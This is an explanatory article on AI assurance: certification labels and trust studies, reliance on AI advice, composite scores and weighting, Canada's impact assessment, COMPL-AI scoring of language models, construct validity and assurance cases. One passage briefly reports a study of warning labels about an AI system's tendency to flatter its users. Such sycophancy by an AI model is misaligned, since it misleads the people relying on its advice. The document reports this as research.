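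Participants were also more interested in safety than in fairness. Most struggled to see how technology could produce unfair results, for example in job applications, and many thought "bias audit" sounded like jargon. A rejected applicant may therefore be least likely to understand the evidence that matters most to her. Some participants were not satisfied by safety tests alone for a self-driving car and wanted to see other people use one first.

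### Experiments with labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland to choose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring. Participants rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated both systems again as if they had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

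Everyone rated the systems before and after seeing the label, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. All the systems were imaginary. The experiment showed that a label can raise trust, but because none of the systems was untrustworthy, it could not show whether a label raises trust in the right ones.

The researchers also found that people misread labels. Of 12 people interviewed, 11 indicated that the label's security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two indicated this for the criteria on "fair user interaction", the category that includes equal treatment. A seal called WebTrust was similarly misread in the early days of online shopping. It assured customers about a shop's business and security practices, but led them to expect better products.

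Later experiments have had mixed results on whether labels affect trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that labels increased both trust and willingness to use AI. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. That reaction is right if a strict certifier has examined every system, but in a voluntary scheme it could hurt a good vendor that never applied. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a possible explanation for the mixed results, which is that labels work best for systems people already find moderately trustworthy.

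People may not find a mathematical proof more convincing than a certificate, though they should. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group had a human adviser. The other three had software: one with no stated checks, one with a certificate from TÜV (a German inspection organisation known for testing cars), and one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

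Average trust in the three software advisers was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, so neither the certificate nor the proof increased it. People with the verified adviser invested a median of €65,000, compared with €50,000 for the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had told participants that the certificate did not guarantee correct results, which may have weakened its effect. They had also explained formal verification only briefly.

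Participants then learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. They rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7 if it had made money and 3.42 if it had lost money. The researchers had assigned the results at random and told participants that the market was partly responsible. People therefore responded far more to a result that depended partly on luck than to a proof, which had almost no effect on them. In an earlier survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used such software called certification very important in choosing an adviser. People may want certificates even if certificates hardly affect their trust.

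A label can also make people more cautious. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for low to high trustworthiness. People trusted products with higher grades more, and rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middle grade. A graded label can therefore lower trust in a bad product, whereas a vendor that fails to earn a simple badge can leave it off. But since the products did not exist, the experiment tested only whether people believed the grades.

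In the most direct test of an unreliable certified system, 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by a company that sells AI services and did not run the experiment, reports that before use, average trust was 3.53 in certified systems and 3.19 in uncertified ones. After use, reliability affected trust most. Unreliable certified systems disappointed people more than unreliable uncertified ones, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

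This is encouraging for recruiters, who may see enough of a tool's mistakes to stop trusting it, but it does not help an applicant, who is assessed by the tool once and never finds out whether it was wrong. Experience is also a poor guide to rare failures, such as a successful attack.

The word used to describe an AI system can change how people see it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those given the "trustworthy" version were more inclined to see the technology as benevolent, but their judgements of particular situations did not differ significantly. This gives some support to the FAA's decision to avoid speaking of trust in AI.

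### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Calibrated reliance* is how often people accept a tool's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*. Calibrated reliance is a better measure than asking people how much they trust a tool, because their answers do not reveal whether they use it well.

Let c be the share of the tool's recommendations that are correct, a the share of correct ones that a recruiter accepts, and r the share of wrong ones she rejects. If each recommendation is simply to pass or reject an applicant, the share of her final decisions that are right is:

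c × a + (1 − c) × r

Suppose the vendor adds explanations, and the recruiter becomes more willing to accept everything. Her a rises from 75% to 90%, while her r falls from 60% to 25%. For 100 recommendations, the results depend on how good the tool is:

| Tool | Explanations | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 80% of the time | No | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 |
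| Correct 80% of the time | Yes | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 77 |
| Correct 60% of the time | No | 45 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 69 |
| Correct 60% of the time | Yes | 54 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 64 |

With the better tool, the explanations lead the recruiter to make more right decisions, even though she catches fewer mistakes. With the worse tool, the same explanations lead her to make fewer right decisions. They make no overall difference when the tool is correct 70% of the time. A vendor that reports only the improvement from 72 to 77 would hide that its explanations made the recruiter worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

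*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust and encouraged people to use AI, but neither result shows that people became better at spotting errors. In 2021 experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

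Explanations can do better if they make checking easier. In maze experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation saved people much of the effort of checking the answer. An explanation from the screening tool such as "no forklift licence" is easier to check against a CV than a list of numerical weights.

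Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that such measures reduce over-reliance but that people like them less. A vendor that designs for customer satisfaction may therefore remove steps that help users catch mistakes. The 2026 study itself tested an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that required users to check its work at certain points. Even so, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking.

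An assessor could measure reliance directly by giving recruiters a set of past applications that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations. This would test the recruiter and the tool together. Experts in another study that OwnYourAI summarises recommended the same for AI that supports doctors, because an accurate system can still lead to bad decisions if its users follow its wrong recommendations.

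### Whether assurance should raise trust

Governments usually treat greater trust as a benefit. According to the UK government's roadmap, assurance can increase confidence in AI and so support its adoption and economic growth. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) describes the ideal as more confidence for developers and buyers, and "wider, safer adoption". The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* links people's comfort with AI to safeguards such as data security, explanations and human oversight, and suggests that politicians could win the public over.

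This is a reasonable aim where people reject useful systems. TechRound describes workshops on an AI tool for social care, after which 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Before the discussion, only 13% had been satisfied with the existing care process. The two figures come from different questions, so they do not measure a rise in trust. Participants also learned how the tool worked and how people reviewed its output, which is far more information than a badge provides.

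Critics reply that people should sometimes trust AI less, as in *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025). Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that competing developers may misrepresent how well their systems perform or exaggerate their commitment to responsible AI. Outsiders' limited access makes this easier. A vendor that pays for assurance to win customers has little reason to publish a report that would put them off. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then did not publish the results.

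CDEI's theory is consistent with the critics' main point, that evidence can lead people to distrust a system. CDEI and the critics disagree about whether a market will supply such evidence. Insurers and cautious buyers have reason to ask for it, but developers mostly do not. Adoption is also a poor measure of success, because it would rise even if people came to trust bad systems.

Suppose people's trust averages 50 out of 100 for good and bad tools alike. If an assurance programme raises it to 70 for both, adoption will probably increase, but people will be no better at choosing between them. If trust rises to 70 for good tools and falls to 30 for bad ones, the programme has succeeded, even though average trust across equal numbers of each is still 50. To get the second result, a government would have to make sure that failed assessments became public as well as successful ones.

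Publishing bad results may still not change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about an AI system's tendency to flatter its users in an experiment with 2,610 people. The warnings lowered trust slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the system's advice influenced people. Job applicants are even less able to act on a warning, because they can rarely choose which tool an employer uses. For them, it matters more that buyers and regulators see the bad results and can refuse the tool.

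## Combining the goals into one score or into an argument

A firm may have good evidence on how well the screening tool explains its decisions, how it treats women and men, and how well it resists manipulation. The firm still has to make a single decision about whether to use the tool. It could combine the results into a *composite score*, one number made from the metrics of several goals. It could also write out an argument for using the tool and check the evidence for each step.

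### Why people want a score

Car buyers can look up fuel consumption, stopping distances and crash ratings, many of them measured by independent testers. Hallensleben (2025) complains in *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)* that buyers of AI systems often have little more than marketing prose to compare. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* points out that this also hurts honest vendors, because buyers can't tell a good system from one that is only well advertised.

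A score would also help people other than buyers. A regulator could ban hiring tools that score below 70, and a government could check whether the average tool on sale in 2028 was better than the average in 2026. Managers who don't understand error rates could still understand a number out of 100.

In 2025 Hallensleben chaired the European committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. He also works for Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in measurement. But he rejects a single number because it would combine too many aspects of quality. He recommends about two dozen indicators with several levels each, chosen for a particular use. The comparison with cars supports him, since a large boot doesn't make up for bad brakes.

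NIST also planned the index for its ARIA programme as more than a single number. *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes a tree of results in which each level summarises the more detailed level below it, so that a reader can trace a bad result at the top down to its cause.

### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose an assessor scores two screening tools, X and Y, from 0 to 100 on three goals, then combines the scores in three ways:

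| Tool | Explainability | Fairness | Security | Equal weights | Fairness counted twice | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Y | 65 | 70 | 70 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

With equal weights, X scores higher, at (90 + 50 + 70)/3 = 70 against (65 + 70 + 70)/3 = 68.3 for Y. If fairness counts twice, X scores (90 + 2 × 50 + 70)/4 = 65 and Y scores 68.8, so Y ranks higher. Y also ranks higher on the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

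Neither tool has changed, so the choice of formula alone decides which scores higher. A small change in the weights is also enough to reverse the result. If explainability and security each have a weight of 1 and fairness has a weight of w, X leads by 25 − 20w weighted points. That lead falls to zero at w = 1.25, so anyone who thinks fairness matters more than 1.25 times as much as explainability should prefer Y.

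Equal weights imply that a point of fairness is worth exactly a point of explainability. Someone has to defend that judgement, and a vendor whose system benefits from it would readily do so. An official scheme should therefore fix its weights before anyone sees the results.

The formula also determines whether a strength can offset a failure. With a simple average, X's excellent explanations make up for its poor fairness. A geometric mean penalises uneven results. For a tool with scores of 100, 0 and 100, it gives 0, while the simple average gives 67. The strictest approach is to judge a system by its worst result. Kim and colleagues do this in their assurance reports, where one stage of development below the baseline puts the whole system below it. A regulator could similarly require at least 60 on every goal, and X would then fail however good its explanations were. But a tool with one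 failure would get the same verdict as a tool with three, so buyers also need the separate results.

Adding the scores makes sense only if a point means roughly the same on each scale. If the explainability test is so easy that most tools get between 85 and 95, X's score of 90 is ordinary, and its lead over Y on that goal mostly reflects Y's unusually low score. Each score also has a margin of error. If these margins are independent and 5 points each, the difference between the two averages has a margin of about 4, so X's lead of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance.

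### Canada's points and duties

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that government departments must complete before they automate a decision, has grown since CDEI described it in 2021. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and it works as follows:

1. The department answers the risk questions, which are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data can add 55 points and questions about effects on people and the environment 52. The remaining 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.
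2. It answers the mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, about matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and ways to appeal.
3. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise the risk score stays the same.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.
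5. The level determines the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on grants for home repairs, and the project gets 45 of 169 risk points, or 26.6%, which puts it at Level II. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review projects at Level II and above. With 62 mitigation points, the department can reduce the score to 38.25, or 22.6%, which is Level I. With 61, it gets no reduction, so one answer about mitigation could decide whether the project needs a peer review.

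Some real projects are rated Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used in processing claims gives a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score did not reduce the risk score, but the project was still rated Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify the public.

The score is the department's own estimate of how much could go wrong if it automates the decision. It does not measure whether the system is accurate, fair or secure. A well-built system for deciding asylum claims should score higher than a badly built one for booking meeting rooms, because more depends on it. The score has no pass mark and is meant to direct scrutiny to the projects that need it most. A rough score is reasonable for this purpose, because a mistake leads to too much or too little checking rather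 than to a false certificate of quality.

However, the scheme has a serious flaw in how it treats unknown answers. The instructions tell a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, the department gets a lower risk score for not knowing. A department that has never investigated whether its system works badly for disabled people could be rated lower risk than one that investigated and found a problem. NIST's framework, by contrast, warns that failure to measure a risk does not make the risk low.

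Departments have to publish their results, so outsiders can at least challenge the answers. Scores for projects from different years may not be comparable, because officials have revised the questions and the scoring algorithm, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

### Scoring language models against the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains few numbers, so researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to add numerical measures. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, which come from the expert group's 2019 guidelines. It turns the principles into technical requirements, such as resistance to cyberattacks, and tests each requirement with existing benchmarks, such as a set of prompt injection attacks. It converts every result to a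 scale from 0 to 1, then takes simple averages to get a score for each requirement, then for each principle, and then overall.

They tested 12 language models, all of which developers have since replaced. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, and Mistral-7B Instruct was one of two models with the lowest:

| Principle | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.40 |
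| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The models differ by 0.43 on robustness and safety but by only 0.12 overall. One reason is that every model scored extremely well on privacy and well-being, which raised all the overall scores and narrowed the gaps between them. Without those two principles, the averages would be 0.74 and 0.55.

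The privacy scores are also weak evidence that a model protects personal data. Guldimann and colleagues report that current benchmarks could not detect memorised personal data in any of the models, so every model got full marks on that requirement.

The researchers included benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and coding in the transparency score because the Act requires developers to document what their models can do. A model can therefore raise its transparency score by getting better at coding, even if its developer publishes nothing new. The score leaves out explainability, which most people would expect to find under transparency, because the researchers found no adequate tools for measuring it in language models. They also found nothing about human oversight that could be measured in a model by itself, so the overall score covers only five of the six principles.

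Guldimann and colleagues justify simple averages by noting that the Act does not rank its requirements, but a law can require several things without ranking them. Excellent cybersecurity doesn't excuse the vendor of the screening tool from providing the technical documentation. The worst result, or a list of requirements met and missed, would be closer to how the Act works than an average.

The researchers state that their software is not an official compliance audit, and that they mainly wanted to help developers find weaknesses rather than to rank models. Its scores were still used to compare models on a public leaderboard. eeNews Europe's *LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models* reports that LatticeFlow AI placed two DeepSeek models at the bottom of the leaderboard for cybersecurity.

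Another benchmark, LARA, puts AI agents in simulated workplaces and checks whether they break EU law. In June 2026 the best model complied 63% of the time and the worst 7%, according to MolTrust (2026). COMPL-AI averages a model's results on laboratory benchmarks, while LARA measures how often an agent acts lawfully, but a vendor could describe either score as "compliance with EU law".

### The scores of Feras Batarseh and colleagues

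The academic survey *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines assurance as a process for ensuring that a system's results are valid, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair, among other things. It also scores research papers, rather than AI systems, out of ten. A paper gets one point for each of ten features, such as providing a dataset, presenting a formal method or describing a real application.

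The score is meant to help readers find useful papers, but it can favor confident researchers over candid ones. A paper gains one point each for declaring successful results, declaring success in reaching an assured system, and having no obvious limitations. A method from a paper with ten points is not necessarily better at finding faults in a screening tool than one from a paper with six.

Later work scores the systems themselves. Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues (2022), who include NIST researchers, argue that assurance involves quantifying capabilities and risks in several dimensions, including data quality, security and explainability. Sikder, Batarseh and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Scoring Methods for Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, present two methods that should work for any kind of model:

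- The *Adversarial Logging Scoring Pipeline* records and scores a model's actions to detect inputs from attackers. It also checks the training data, and uses game theory to improve the model.
- The *Requirements Feedback Scoring Pipeline* searches for the best settings for a model. It then scores subjective goals, such as ethical behaviour, by combining statistical measures with answers from users.

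The researchers tried both on cases that included a water distribution network and a telecoms network. A score for suspicious inputs is fairly clear there, because engineers can stage an attack and see whether the method detects it. A score for ethics is harder to interpret because it depends partly on which users answer. Recruiters who save hours with the screening tool might rate it higher than the applicants it rejects would.

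### Whether a metric measures what its name suggests

Adjusting the weights cannot repair a composite score if its ingredients measure the wrong things. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a metric measures the concept it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied it to computer systems and divided it into seven components. For the screening tool, an assessor could use them to examine the ratio of women's to men's pass rates as a measure of fairness:

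| Component | Question | Answer for the ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since a large gap looks unfair |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant aspect of the concept? | No, since it ignores who was qualified |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the concept? | Not always, since error rates can give the opposite verdict |
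| Discriminant validity | Does it also capture something else? | Yes, since it changes if an advertisement attracts less qualified men |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | The assessor could check whether low ratios precede successful discrimination claims |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the concept? | The assessor could check whether tools trained on prejudiced decisions have worse ratios |
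| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | A vendor might pass unqualified women to improve the ratio |

The ratio passes the easiest of these checks and does poorly on several others. It can still be useful, but an assessor should call it a ratio of pass rates, not a measure of fairness.

Validity is different from *reliability*, which means that repeated measurements give consistent results. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. An assessor can reduce random errors by testing more applications, but this will not make the ratio a measure of whether qualified women get through.

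In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They began with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 from six leading conferences. A keyword search, an AI screen and a manual check reduced these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts answered a set of questions about each one.

Almost every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often those of concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it should, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

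The review covers academic benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence about the private tests firms run on their own systems. The experts' answers also involved judgement. When two experts read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the main findings are too lopsided for such disagreements to reverse them.

About 61% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed treated their subject as a composite of several abilities. They recommend measuring each ability separately, but accept that combining several measures of one concept can help when no single measure is adequate. That supports averaging three tests of resistance to prompt injection, but not averaging those tests with a measure of fairness, which is a different concept.

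### The study behind the 38%

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum review of AI governance tools from around the world, estimates that as many as 38% of them may use harmful metrics. The tools include questionnaires and frameworks as well as software, and Canada's assessment is one of them. The sample had 18 tools, so 38% is about seven, and one tool more or less would change the figure by more than five percentage points.

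Kaye and Dixon looked for methods that other researchers had criticised. One was the American four-fifths rule, which some tools apply as an automatic test of bias. Software that only compares a ratio with 0.8 leaves out the further questions that American agencies ask, and firms may run it in countries whose law has no such rule. Kaye and Dixon said in the IAPP article *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that the rule was spreading because it is easy to automate.

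The other methods were SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Six of the 18 tools mentioned one or both. The objection is that people typically use them to explain one output at a time, so they are a poor guide to how the model behaves in general.

These criticisms are reasonable, but the 38% is the share of tools that mention or promote the methods, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the review, and a document can mention SHAP as one option among many. The figure is better evidence that official bodies recommend metrics without first checking whether they are valid for the purpose. It does not show that 38% of tools produce harmful results, or that anyone came to harm.

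### An argument in place of a number

Safety engineers combine evidence in an *assurance case* instead of a score. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and support each one separately. An assurance case has no total score, so good security can't compensate for unfairness unless someone explicitly argues that it should.

Researchers in Britain have extended the method from safety to ethics. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York developed Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, an online platform where a team can build a case, drawn as a diagram, for goals such as fairness or explainability. York's *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) provides a reusable template based on justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for human autonomy, and applies it to an imaginary robot taxi service. For national security, CETaS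 (2024), a research centre at the Turing Institute, proposes a model in which the parties create the case together. This allows a buyer to ask for evidence that a vendor would not have volunteered.

Suppose the firm wants to claim that version 4 of the screening tool is fair enough, as between women and men, to use on warehouse applications from January to June. It divides the claim into four parts and collects evidence from a trial:

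| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Women pass at no less than 80% of the men's rate | The tool passed 36% of 4,000 women and 40% of 6,000 men, a ratio of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95) |
| The share of rejected applicants who could do the job is at most three percentage points higher for women than for men | Recruiters who didn't know the tool's verdicts thought 8.0% of 1,000 rejected women and 7.5% of 1,000 rejected men could do the job |
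| A gap in employment turns a pass into a rejection in at most 0.2% of cases | Testers submitted 2,000 applications with and without a gap, and no pass became a rejection |
| Rejected applicants can get a recruiter to reconsider within five days | Testers made 50 appeals, and recruiters answered all of them in time |

The firm also has to argue that these four parts are enough. The ratio shows unequal results, and the check on rejected applicants shows whether the tool rejects capable women more often than capable men. The test of employment gaps covers a known risk to people who stopped work to care for children, and the appeals give applicants a remedy when the tool is wrong. The firm should add that the trial applications came from its own warehouses and that it tested the version it will use.

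A critic can then offer a *rebuttal*, a reason why the claim might be false even if all the evidence is genuine. The obvious rebuttal here is to the second sub-claim. If recruiters underestimate women, they will agree with a tool that learned from recruiters' past decisions, so their agreement proves very little.

The firm can test this by offering a paid trial shift to 200 of the rejected women and 200 of the rejected men. Suppose 20% of the women and 8% of the men do the work to the required standard. The difference is 12 percentage points, and the limit is three. The second sub-claim therefore fails, the main claim loses its support, and the firm has to repair the tool or stop using it. In a composite score, three good results might have outweighed this one. If the trial had found no such difference, the firm could have added the result to its case, as better evidence than the recruiters'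 opinions.

The case still depends on judgement, because somebody chose the limits of 80% and three points. But a regulator or a trade union can see each limit and object to it, which is much harder when the same choices are inside a formula. Someone could also object that the claim covers only sex, and ask the firm for a separate case for ethnicity.

### The weaknesses of assurance cases

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. This *confirmation bias* contributed to the deaths of all 14 people on board a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

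One remedy is to give somebody the job of attacking the assurance case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommended that writers search for reasons to doubt their claims and record how they answered them. An outsider would probably do this better than the vendor, because a vendor's employee who finds a strong objection may delay the company's own product launch.

Confidence in a case is also hard to quantify. Suppose the firm is 90% sure of each of its four sub-claims, and the main claim is true only if all four are. If the sub-claims are independent, the firm can be only 66% sure of the main claim. The figure could be as high as 90% if they tend to be true or false together, and as low as 60% in the worst case. The firm rarely knows how its claims are related, and the 90% was probably a guess. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined methods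 for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that they could produce implausible results. An assurance case therefore can't give a buyer a trustworthy figure such as "87% safe", though people may ask for one because the case has no total score.

A computer can compare scores quickly, but an expert has to read each case, check the evidence and think about what is missing. Partnership on AI and Resaro warn that custom evaluations are difficult to compare and expensive, so large companies can afford them but small ones often can't.

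Templates such as York's reduce the cost of preparing cases and make them easier to compare, though a vendor may fill one in without thinking about the dangers of its product. A regulator can also require full cases only where they are worth the effort. It could use a questionnaire like Canada's to pick the systems that need one, provided it changed the scoring so that unknown answers raised the score.
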